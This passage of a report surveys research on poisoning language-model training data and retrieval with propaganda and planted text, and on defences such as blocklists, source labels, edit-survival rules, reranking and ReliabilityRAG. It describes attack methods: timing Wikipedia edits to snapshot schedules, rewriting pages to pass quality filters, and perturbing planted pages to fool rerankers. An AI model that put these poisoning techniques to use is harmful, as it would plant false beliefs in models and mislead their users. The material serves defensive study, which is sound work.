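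*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests whether planted text changes a model's beliefs. Researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with passages that favour one of two competing entities. They then compared the probability each model gave to a sentence favouring that entity with the probability it gave to the same sentence with the names swapped. The test uses no trigger, so any change would show up in ordinary use. The planted passages made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training text, and the lowest of these shares are comparable to Pravda's possible share of a crawl.

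*Layer of Truth* (2025) used far higher doses. Its researchers further trained existing models on text made up entirely of statements about selected facts, with 10% to 100% of them false. Such an experiment can show how a belief changes inside a model, but not how much text someone would have to plant on the open web, where the false version might be one page in thousands.

### The animal-welfare edits

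In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) examined 125 edits that the Pro-Animal Wikipedians made to 115 Wikipedia pages, and concluded that the edits measurably shape how language models handle animal welfare. These volunteers, a loose group, add sourced material about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. By their own account the edits are factual and follow Wikipedia's rules, but they are meant to make animal welfare more prominent.

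Their first method, TrackStar, estimates which documents a model would draw on for a given question. It uses gradients. The gradient of a text is the direction in which training on that text would move the model's weights. If a document and a question have similar gradients, training on the document would also make the model better at predicting the question. In simplified form, the score is

score(d, q) = g(d) · g(q) / (‖g(d)‖ ‖g(q)‖)

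where g(d) is the document's gradient and g(q) the question's. A score near 1 means that the two point in almost the same direction.

The researchers paired each of 36 sections about animal welfare with another section of the same article, on a subject such as the company's history or store locations. This controls for differences between articles, such as popularity and writing quality. They then had Llama 3.1 8B rank all 72 sections for 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 general questions about the same companies and people. A random ranking would give the animal-welfare sections 50% of the top five places on average. They filled 68% for the animal-welfare questions and 52% for the general questions, and the second figure is indistinguishable from chance.

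The first result isn't very striking, because a question about a supermarket's egg policy ought to match a passage about that policy better than one about its store locations, whoever wrote the passage. The second result is slightly puzzling, because if the scores tracked the subject well, questions about store numbers should have favoured the control sections and the share should have fallen below half. The ranking also contained only the 72 sections. The test therefore doesn't show that Llama had learned from the edits in its original training, or even that its corpus included them.

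The second method, MAGIC, gets closer to cause and effect. It trains a model, records each step and works backwards to estimate what would have happened without a particular document. It reports the change in loss, the logarithm of perplexity:

influence(d, q) ≈ loss(q, all documents) − loss(q, all documents except d)

A negative number means the document helped the model predict the question. For this test, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.2 1B on 118 animal-welfare sections and 118 random passages from Wikipedia, and repeated this five times with the documents in different orders.

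In all five runs, the ten most influential documents for the animal-welfare questions came from the volunteers' edits, compared with four to six of the top ten for the general questions. On average, each edit lowered the loss on animal-welfare questions by 0.0028 to 0.0039 more than a random passage did, or roughly 0.3% in perplexity. The difference for general questions was six to 30 times smaller but still statistically significant in four of the five runs. Edits with concrete, dated details, such as one about a restaurant group's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens, tended to have the most influence.

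In the last test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on the animal-welfare sections and another on the random passages and measured how well each copy predicted both kinds of text.

| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on control text |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the animal-welfare edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on random Wikipedia passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

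Each copy improved on the kind of text it had trained on. The copy trained on the edits had 32% lower perplexity on animal-welfare text than the copy trained on random passages. The abstract calls this text "held-out", meaning the copy had not trained on it, but the methods section doesn't describe a separate test set. If the researchers tested the copy on its own training text, part of the improvement is memorisation.

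The larger problem is that none of the controls was animal-welfare text by other writers. They were unrelated sections of the same articles in the first test and random Wikipedia passages in the other two. The tests therefore show that training on text about animal welfare makes a model better at predicting text about animal welfare, which would be true of almost any subject. They can't show that these particular edits had an effect beyond what the model would have learned from newspapers and charities. Brazilek and colleagues recommend a topic-matched control for future work. They also acknowledge that they measured how well models predict text, not what chatbots tell people.

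The researchers nevertheless argue that the edits have already shaped leading models. They estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a leading model than in their experiment, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and train on it several times. This estimate uses the wrong baseline, the trillion or so tokens of a small model's original training. The measured effects come from fine-tuning, in which the edits supplied half or all of the documents. If each of the 118 sections had 1,000 tokens and a leading model saw each one nine times, the edits would make up about one token in 14 million of the researchers' example corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Influence need not shrink in exact proportion to the edits' share of the data, as the backdoor experiments show, but nothing in this study supports a factor of two to five.

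They also argue that news reports and charities' press releases contain the same facts and reinforce the edits. This makes a large model more likely to reproduce the facts about the caged hens, but it weakens the case that the model needed Wikipedia to learn them. The researchers also have an interest in the result. Gnauck belongs to the editing group, and all three disclose ties to animal-welfare organisations, which would welcome a cheap way to influence AI.

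In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) report a stricter test that casts doubt on part of the earlier evidence. They explain that perplexity does not distinguish knowing a subject's vocabulary from taking a position on it. In a preliminary experiment, moral language seemed to affect a model strongly, but the difference in perplexity almost vanished when they rewrote the passages so that both versions used nearly the same animal-welfare terms. MAGIC also gave unstable results when the documents differed only in style, although Brazilek and Dunn still defend its use in the first study, where the documents covered different subjects.

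The new test compares two answers to the same question. Both use nearly the same words about animals, but only one reaches a pro-animal conclusion. The preference score is the difference between the average log-probabilities per token that the model assigns to the two answers. Brazilek and Dunn fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on sets of 100 short passages that differed in one feature of style, then repeated this with Mistral 7B, which is about seven times as large. Llama's score was 0.19 higher after training on passages that stated claims with certainty than after training on tentative ones. Moral vocabulary and emotional words also raised the score, while hedged wording and concrete sensory description lowered it. Several of these effects were much weaker in Mistral.

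Training text can change which position a small model prefers, at least when it is the only text in a round of fine-tuning. But Llama already preferred the pro-animal answer to 48 of the 50 questions before this training, with an average score of 0.77, and most of the fine-tuned versions scored lower. Wikipedia's rules also require the neutral, descriptive style that helped the pro-animal position least in this test. An edit about a supermarket's broken promise might therefore teach a model that the promise existed, and lead it to mention the promise when someone asks about the supermarket, without making its answers any more sympathetic to hens.

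## Using source ratings to filter and label training data

Planted text is hard to remove from a model that has trained on it, so a developer has to deal with it while assembling the corpus. With source ratings, the developer could leave out pages from low-rated publishers, or keep them and label each page so that the model learns where it came from. Wikipedia needs an extra precaution because a developer may copy an edit that other editors are about to remove.

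### Blocklists of domains

The simplest filter is a blocklist. Common Crawl stores each page with its web address, so a program can discard any page whose domain is on the list.

Lists of unreliable publishers are easy to find. *CRED-1* (2026) merges two of them into a list of 2,672 domains. One is Melissa Zimdars's list of misleading sites, which Baigutanova and colleagues compared with Wikipedia's list. The other contains sites that the ratings organisation Media Bias/Fact Check scores low or very low for factual reporting. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses a larger dataset, which combines six databases into one score for each of 11,520 news domains. The paper treats domains below 0.33 as unreliable and those above 0.66 as reliable, but a developer could set other cutoffs.

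Even the larger dataset covers a tiny part of the web, and a blocklist can't filter out a domain that nobody has rated. It also misses a blocked site's articles when another site copies them, as the Pravda network does with articles from Russian news agencies. Some ratings, such as Wikipedia's for CNET, depend on when an article was published.

### From Wikipedia's references to educational scores

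A classifier can be used on any page, rated or not, because it scores the text. Developers train it to distinguish examples of good pages from ordinary ones. They then run it over a whole crawl and keep the pages that most resemble the good examples, so the result depends heavily on which examples they choose.

Meta filtered web pages for its first LLaMA models partly by whether they resembled pages that Wikipedia cites. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that about two-thirds of the training text came from five Common Crawl releases from 2017 to 2020. Software removed duplicate lines, non-English pages and low-quality text. *Dolma* (2024) explains that the software judged quality partly by perplexity under a small language model trained on Wikipedia, so pages that read least like Wikipedia scored worst. Meta then trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia articles cite from random pages,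 and discarded every page that the classifier did not label as a reference.

Wikipedia editors' choices of sources influenced what LLaMA learned, but only indirectly. A page could pass Meta's classifier without a Wikipedia citation if it resembled pages that had one. Meta gave few details of the classifier, so the developers of RedPajama, an open imitation of the LLaMA corpus, built their own. According to *RedPajama* (2024), they extracted 38 million links from Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 pages and trained a classifier on the words in them, ignoring word order. They then dropped every page that scored below 0.25. This procedure ignores who published a page and how editors rate the publisher, so RT and Reuters articles about the same battle, which share many words, could easily get similar scores.

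Later developers chose other examples of good text. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) compares several choices under the same conditions. For each one, the researchers trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents, half good examples and half random web pages. They kept the top-scoring 10% of a web crawl, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it and tested the model on 22 tasks, such as common-sense and science questions. On their scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. With Wikipedia articles as the good examples, the model scored 35.7. A mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, similar to the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, gave 37.5. The best result, 41.0, came from combining synthetic examples of an assistant following instructions with popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

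This test only approximated LLaMA's filter, because its Wikipedia examples were Wikipedia articles rather than the pages those articles cite. DCLM also tested something closer to a reputation score by keeping the top 20% of pages by PageRank, which estimates a page's importance from the links pointing to it. A smaller model trained on these pages scored 26.1, slightly worse than the 27.5 it reached without this filter. Adding Wikipedia, books and other curated text helped models trained on weakly filtered crawls but slightly hurt the one trained on DCLM's best crawl data.

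FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens that the AI company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. To select its pages, the company had the language model Llama 3 rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. It then trained a much smaller classifier on those ratings and used it to score the whole corpus. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), this filter raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

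Comparisons of the two corpora have produced different results. DCLM's researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens from each, and the model trained on their own corpus scored 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 37.3% for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. *SmolLM2* (2025), also from Hugging Face, found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU, that those trained on DCLM did better on common-sense tests, and that a 60:40 mixture worked well.

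None of these comparisons tested whether a model repeats false stories, so a developer could raise all of these scores without removing a single Pravda page. DCLM's filter may also be bad at judging news. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined the pages that such a classifier ranked highest and lowest. It suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat news-article formatting as a sign of low quality, because so many of its examples of good text were questions and answers. A filter like that would discard good reporting along with propaganda.

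Propagandists can also rewrite a page to get it past the filter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, told to keep the information the same, and scored both versions with three educational classifiers. The average score rose on all three. On FineWeb-Edu's, for example, it went from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages moved from below the usual cutoff of 3 to above it. The Social Design Agency's planned clone of Wikipedia would not need rewriting, since most of its text would come from Wikipedia.

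### Whose writing the filters keep

Quality filters can also remove honest writing by people whose style differs from the filters' training examples. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) applied a filter modelled on GPT-3's to articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas tended to score higher, though the filter's designers meant only to exclude text unlike mainstream news and Wikipedia. The study's statistical model explains a relatively small part of the variation in scores, so a school's location is a poor guide to how any one article will score.

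A list of rated publishers would avoid this bias about style, but developers would have to decide how to treat unrated publishers, including most school newspapers. Admitting only well-rated publishers would exclude those newspapers, while removing only low-rated ones would keep them along with every propaganda site that raters haven't noticed yet. The second policy suits a training corpus better, because a model needs varied text and most of the web is unrated. Developers would then need other defences against new propaganda sites, such as detecting networks of copied pages.

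### Teaching a model which sources to trust

Filtering discards text that a model might need, such as a government's account of its own policy, while labelling keeps the text and adds information about its origin. Models usually train on unlabelled text from many sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, argues that as a result they can tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

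*Steerable by Design* (2026) expresses the problem as a formula. If a corpus mixes several sources f, the model's prediction for the next word is an average over them:

p(word | text) = Σ p(word | text, f) × p(f | text)

The last term is the model's estimate of which source the text comes from. Suppose a word that completes a rumour has a probability of 0.9 in forum posts and 0.1 in encyclopedia articles. If the text so far seems 20% likely to be a forum post, the word's overall probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If a few chatty sentences raise the 20% to 80%, the word's probability rises to 0.74. Whoever writes the text can therefore influence the model's estimate of its source. If the developer supplies f as a label, the model no longer has to estimate the source.

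*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can also learn to rely more on text with one label than on text with another. The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced many of the names with meaningless aliases. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions, such as "xyz means Cleopatra", and on questions and answers that used the aliases. Each definition began with one of two labels, both random strings of letters. Definitions with the first label always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did. For example, if the first label came before "xyz means Cleopatra", the answer to what xyz did was "Queen".

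In a second round of training, the model received only new definitions, with no questions that could confirm or contradict them. When asked about the new aliases, it answered more accurately if the definition had carried the first tag, even though all the new definitions were true. The model had learned in the first round which tag to rely on, and this changed how much it learned from later text. Raszewski and De Kock designed their sockpuppet detector to learn how to learn. Here the same kind of ability emerged from ordinary training, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues call it implicit meta-learning.

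The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models. But it disappeared when the alias came after the person's name. When the researchers asked directly who an alias referred to, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the trusted one, which remains unexplained.

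Labels would also make rating mistakes more harmful. When the tags were highly predictive but not perfect, the model absorbed false definitions with the trusted tag more strongly than true ones with the distrusted tag. If a real model behaved the same way, a propagandist who took over a highly rated newspaper, or persuaded the raters to rate a bad one highly, would gain more influence over it than over a model trained without labels.

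### Web addresses as labels

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labelled real web text by putting each document's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of it. The model could read the domain but was not trained to predict it. They removed the labels for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion, using a third less data.

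The labels also gave users some control over the finished model. It answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions correctly with no label, 60.9% when each question followed the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% when each followed the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Putting Wikipedia's address first made the model's writing less toxic. So the model had associated the addresses with different kinds of text, even though nobody had rated them.

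However, Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with hashes, meaningless codes that stay the same for each site, and concluded that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A model can use such a grouping to learn that certain pages share a style or subject without knowing which publisher is reliable, so the faster learning may have had little to do with reputation.

Two follow-up studies from the Swiss university EPFL complicate the result. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), a model trained with full web addresses performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinarily trained model did after 100 billion, but only when the test prompts included worked examples. Topic labels and whole-number scores for educational quality did not speed up training. The researchers also failed to reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' exact method,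 perhaps because they used different training data and tests.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then found that quality scores do help if they are detailed enough. Scores with one decimal place worked almost as well as web addresses, while the same scores rounded to 3, 4 or 5 made no difference. The domain and the rest of the address each helped a little on their own, and the full address helped most. The researchers think the domain usually indicates format and quality, and the rest indicates the topic. They also recovered part of the gain by putting the same five new, meaningless tokens before every document. They write that they still don't clearly understand why labels work.

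Developers have started using such labels anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model, released that year, whose developers put the content type, language, subject area and source in front of every training document.

None of these experiments tested real reliability ratings. Krasheninnikov and colleagues made up their sources, Gao and colleagues used web addresses, and the EPFL scores measured how educational a page was. *MAPLE* (2026) labels real news articles, but by web address, country and continent, not by accuracy. It is therefore unknown whether putting "generally unreliable" in front of a page would make a model less likely to treat its claims as true.

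A fair test would be to train one model with real ratings and another with the same ratings shuffled among publishers, then ask both about false stories from the low-rated sites. The shuffled ratings serve as a control because even meaningless groupings can speed up learning. A third model trained with only web addresses would show whether the ratings help beyond what a model can infer from a publisher's name. If the EPFL result about rounded scores also holds for reliability, Wikipedia's five ratings may be too coarse to help. The continuous scores for 11,520 news domains might be a better place to start.

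### Edits that survive in a snapshot

Developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes regularly. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the software copied it. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but correcting the live article doesn't change a snapshot that already contains the bad edit, so everyone who trains on that snapshot still gets the bad version.

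The risk from an edit made at a random time depends on how long it stays up. If the software copies an article once, at a random moment in a 30-day month, an edit that stays up for d days that month has a d/30 chance of being in the copy. That chance is about 0.14% for vandalism that lasts an hour, and about 57% for an edit that lasts 17 days, as the altered text about Amish Shah did before the 2026 midterms.

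Real snapshots follow a public schedule, which raises the risk from someone who plans ahead. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a person who timed edits to the schedule could have altered the snapshot's copy of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, if nothing else stopped them. They call this estimate conservative, but say that blocks and limits on rapid editing would probably keep anyone from reaching it. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were more exposed than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. They worked only from public records, made no edits and warned the Wikimedia Foundation before publishing.

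"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" proposes two defences. The Wikimedia Foundation could copy articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when a particular page will be copied. It could also delay releasing each snapshot and first apply any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. About half of the bad edits that editors eventually revert are gone within five minutes, and about 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would keep most of them out of the snapshot.

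A developer doesn't have to wait for the Foundation, because Wikipedia publishes every article's editing history. The developer could admit only text that has stayed in an article for 30 days, which would exclude the 17-day edit no matter when the software made its copy. The rule has to cover deletions too, because a program that checked only new text would still have copied Shah's article without the passage that called him a moderate. It should also ignore brief interruptions, so that a vandal who blanks a page for one minute doesn't restart the 30-day count for all the text on it.

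A model trained under this rule would miss the last month of deaths, elections and scientific results. It would also learn errors that editors had corrected during that month, because the rule delays good corrections as long as bad edits. The delay may be acceptable for training, since developers usually spend months preparing a model after they collect its text. A chatbot that looks up today's news would need a much shorter delay.

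Developers could reduce delays by holding back only suspicious edits. *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) describes models that predict, in 47 languages, whether editors will revert an edit. A program could admit low-risk changes after a day and hold the others for a month. But these models learn from past reverts, so they may miss the subtle, well-sourced changes that professional firms make.

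An edit's survival is also weak evidence of its accuracy when few people read the page. Stoner's invented championship stayed on Wikipedia until he revealed it himself, so a 30-day rule would have let it through. Counting page views instead of days might work better. An article about a candidate can pass a threshold of several thousand views within weeks, but one about a card game could take years.

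Most of the rest of the web has no public editing history and no community that reverts bad changes. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and publish under a name that readers, and perhaps raters, still trust. Carlini and colleagues found expired domains in all ten image datasets they examined, but no evidence that anyone had bought one to poison a dataset. A rating should therefore cover a publisher for a specific period, as Wikipedia's ratings of CNET do, and lapse when the owner changes.

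### What to record about a crawl

When someone exposes a propaganda network, a developer needs to find out quickly whether its model was trained on the network's pages. DFRLab could count Pravda's pages in Common Crawl, but it had to infer what Llama was trained on by checking which passages the model could reproduce. Meta could answer the question directly if it kept a record for every page in its training data.

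| Record for each page | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Full address, time of the crawl and a hash of the text | Whether the page has changed since the developer copied it |
| For Wikipedia, the revision number and the sources each passage cites | Whether the model trained on an edit that editors later reverted, or on claims from a low-rated source |
| The publisher's rating, the list it came from and its date | Which pages to reconsider when raters change their minds |
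| Each filter's version, score and decision | Which step kept or removed a publisher's pages |
| Other addresses with the same text | Whether apparently separate sources are copies |
| How many times the page appeared in training, and with what label | How much influence the page could have had |

The developer has to save Wikipedia's citations early, before links are removed from the text. Meta removed hyperlinks from the Wikipedia articles in LLaMA's corpus, according to *RedPajama*, so the model saw claims without links to their sources. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if even one character changes. It can show that a page has changed, but not that anyone tampered with it. Carlini and colleagues downloaded 2.9 million images from a dataset first collected in 2018, and only 1.1 million still matched the originals, but site owners often resize or compress images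 for innocent reasons.

The records should include discarded pages. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether a filter removed mostly propaganda or mostly local newspapers, or whether it removed far more from one language than another. An auditor should also read a random sample of discarded pages from each language, because totals can't show whether those pages should have been removed.

Publishing everything would help outsiders check the developer's work, but it would also let propagandists see which of their pages had passed and adjust the rest. The developer could avoid this by publishing only the totals for each domain and letting independent auditors see the scores for individual pages.

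## Using source ratings in retrieval

In retrieval, a developer can apply a new source rating starting with the next question, and drop it if the raters change their minds.

### Where a rating can enter

When a chatbot answers from the web, its software usually chooses pages in two steps. First, a retriever picks a few dozen candidates from a large index by matching words or comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A slower program called a reranker then scores each candidate against the question and re-sorts them. The chatbot's model receives only the top few.

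Both steps measure how well a page fits the question. Commercial search engines also measure a site's authority, partly by counting the links to it, but a developer who builds an index and searches it by similarity alone has no measure of authority. The developer could add source ratings in four places.

| Method | What the software does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Drops every page from a low-rated publisher | Loses pages that may be the best evidence of, say, a government's own position |
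| Reranking | Multiplies each page's relevance score by a weight for its publisher | A planted page keeps its place if nothing relevant can replace it |
| Label | Gives the model the page with a note about its publisher | The model may ignore the note |
| Weighted vote | Gets one answer from each source and adds up the weights behind each answer | Copies of one page vote several times |

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) points out that voting also takes a lot of computation when there are many sources, because the model has to write an answer for each one.

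The order of search results can greatly affect a model's accuracy. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) created four fictional webs, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, so that no model could already know the answers. They gave six OpenAI models a search tool and 587 questions. In one condition, they put a single false article with made-up studies and statistics at the top of the first results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although all the true articles were still available. It barely searched more, making 6.6 tool calls per question instead of 6.5, and it remained confident. Accuracy among a small group of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%.

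Newer models may do better. Shah and Ozgur also tested only the top position, so their result doesn't show how much moving a false page down to fifth place would help.

### Weighting the results

The simplest way to lower a page's ranking is to multiply its similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon did in July 2026. They set the weights by judgment: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for governments, 0.75 for established news outlets, 0.50 for blogs, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The software takes the 15 most similar documents, applies the weights and keeps the five with the highest scores, so the weights can't help a good document that isn't among the 15.

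In a test on 120 health documents, the source-rating weights brought in more relevant results but did much less to keep out planted documents. Ten of the documents contained false medical claims written to match the questions. Across ten questions, these took 16 of the 50 available places without the weights and 14 with them. On two questions, the number of planted documents rose from one to two, apparently because the weights had pushed down harmless low-rated pages that previously ranked above the planted ones.

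This result is disappointing, given that the test favoured the method by correctly labelling every planted document as AI-generated or user-generated text. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon labelled planted documents as coming from better sources, the weights suppressed them less. With only ten questions, a difference of two documents could also be chance.

Ordinary rerankers, which don't use information about publishers, already stop some attacks. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, measured how often planted text made a model give the attacker's answer. For prompt injection, in which the planted page contains instructions to the model, a reranker cut the success rate from 67.2% to 2.4%. For plain disinformation, which is closer to what a propaganda site publishes, the rate fell only from 37.0% to 27.6%.

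Yang and colleagues then designed a stronger attack. A language model writes a page that states the false answer immediately, sounds like an encyclopedia, adds plausible context and stays on the question. A program then changes about 1% of the text, character by character, to raise the reranker's score. This attack worked well against systems with a reranker, even with a single planted page. A publisher's rating could be a useful second obstacle because it doesn't depend on how a page is written, but Yang and colleagues did not test such ratings.

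### What models do with a source's name

A label is only useful if the model takes it into account. *The SMeL Test*, from August 2025, measured whether models do this, using documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. The documents imitated seven kinds of source, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy theories, and each came with its supposed origin. The prompt included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy documents.

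In one task, the only document that answered the question came from an untrustworthy source, and the model should have declined to answer. Every model got this wrong more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the source's claim nearly every time. The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. They could also identify the better sources when asked directly. Models that reason step by step before answering did best, but larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones from the same series.

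The task with a single bad source resembles a data void, where no good page exists to contradict the planted one. A label would therefore help least in data voids, where planted pages are most likely to be found.

A newer and larger study used real news sites. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told the model that a named site gave a different answer and asked again. The 132 sites had reliability scores that other researchers had combined from several sets of ratings. A model that took reliability into account should have changed its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one.

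A site's reliability barely affected how much it influenced the model. When the researchers compared two sites making the same claim, the more reliable one had more influence in only 51% to 52% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Popularity had about twice as much effect as reliability, though both effects were tiny. Newer and larger models were better at resisting claims that would take them further from the truth, but no better at distinguishing sources.

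Asking the model to rate the site before answering helped somewhat. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the expert scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. How much the answer changed correlated at 0.46 with the model's own rating, but only 0.09 with the expert score. The models' answers partly followed their own ratings, but those ratings were a mediocre guide. In a smaller experiment, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model rate how trustworthy retrieved documents were before it rewrote its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. The model's score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

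A developer could instead give the model the experts' rating. However, *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) suggests that models may misuse a number even when they have it. Its researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, and told them which option an "independent predictor" had chosen and how often that predictor was right. If the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the other three options at random, Bayes' rule says that its choice should multiply the odds of that option against any other by

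r ÷ ((1 − r)/3)

At r = 25% this equals 1, so the prediction is uninformative and should not affect the model's answer. At r = 0 it equals 0, so the model should rule the option out. Both models instead moved towards the predicted option in both cases, and a predictor with 1% accuracy moved them more than one with 5%. Mentioning an answer seems to have influenced the models more than the stated accuracy did.

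Models do respond to broad kinds of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables of invented facts, each attributed to an invented source. Eleven of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. This is compatible with the results of Ashkinaze and colleagues. The models in Schuster's experiment had no earlier beliefs about the answers, and a model may have learned that governments are more dependable than anonymous accounts without having learned which of two news sites is more accurate. A table of publisher ratings could supply that information.

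Developers can also make a model depend less on low-rated text, rather than only labeling it. *ReliableRAG* describes earlier systems that do this by training the model to use credibility labels or by lowering its attention weights for low-rated documents. Attention weights control how much each passage contributes to the next word.

### Finding documents that agree

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, take a different approach. Their software removes suspicious documents before the model writes its final answer.

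The model first answers the question from each document separately, and the software drops any document that leads to "I don't know". A smaller program then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software builds a graph with a point for each document and a line between any two whose answers conflict, then looks for the largest set of points with no lines between them (a maximum independent set). The model writes the final answer from the documents in that set.

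The software considers a document's reliability rank only to break ties between equally large sets of agreeing documents, so five low-ranked pages that agree would beat two high-ranked ones. In the researchers' example of a tie, documents 1, 2 and 3 agree with one another, and so do documents 1, 2 and 5. The software chooses the set with document 3, because that document ranks higher.

For larger searches, the software repeatedly draws small samples of documents, picking higher-weighted documents more often. The model answers from each sample, and the software looks for the largest consistent set of answers. In the main tests, it drew 20 samples of two documents each from the top 50 results, and weighted each document 10% less than the one ranked above it.

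Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a planted document entering the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most one-fifth of the documents are planted and that the contradiction checker is accurate enough. If m is the number of honest documents, the checker's error rates must satisfy

ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

Here ε₁ is the chance that the checker reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ is the chance that it misses one between an honest answer and a planted one. The constant μ lies between 0 and ½, δ lies between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. A larger μ allows more false contradictions but fewer missed ones.

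The limit on false contradictions is strict. With ten documents, two of them planted, ε₁ must be below 6.25% whatever the value of μ. With 50 documents, ten of them planted, it must be below 1.25%. The checker that Shen and colleagues used classifies about 91% of pairs correctly on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These figures suggest that a real system could easily exceed the limit, although they aren't the same as ε₁. With a perfect checker, the method would work as long as fewer than half of the documents were planted.

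The proof also assumes that planted documents contradict honest ones. That holds for a false answer to a factual question, but when public-relations firms change the emphasis of a Wikipedia article, their edits may not contradict anything. Where honest sources disagree, the method may discard a legitimate minority view.

The method usually preserved accuracy in the experiments. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions used to test retrieval systems, GPT-4o-mini answered 77% correctly with ten ordinary search results. A prompt injection in the top result reduced that to 49%. With the defence, accuracy was 76% without an attack and 70% with one. For the smaller model Mistral-7B, a prompt injection in the tenth result reduced accuracy from 64% to 12% without the defence, and from 70% to 60% with it. The extra checks increased Mistral's typical response time from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

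One robustness test casts doubt on the explanation for these gains. The researchers reversed each of the contradiction checker's results with a probability of one half, which made its output random. Mistral still answered 51% of the questions correctly with a planted page in tenth place, compared with 12% for the undefended system. Much of the protection therefore did not depend on detecting contradictions. It probably came from discarding several documents and favouring those near the top.

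Favouring the top results is risky if the planted page is among them. In tests with 50 documents, a planted page in first place entered the final set for 61.4% of questions, compared with 12.3% from 25th place and 0.8% from 50th. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have had decades of practice at keeping manipulated pages away from the top. That argument is less reassuring in a data void, since VIGINUM found a Pravda site in first place for an obscure phrase. Shen and colleagues mention that explicit source ratings could replace rank as the weights, but they only tested rank. Ratings would help if raters already knew the site.

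### Several planted pages at once

A network of sites can put more than one page into the results. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested defences when three or five of the ten results were planted pages supporting the same false answer. The table shows the share of questions from the HotpotQA dataset on which the model gave the attacker's answer. RobustRAG, an older defence, combines evidence from separate documents by looking for keywords they share.

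| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 planted pages | GPT-4o, 5 planted pages | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted pages | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 30% | 74% | 77% |
| RobustRAG | 30% | 33% | 33% | 62% |
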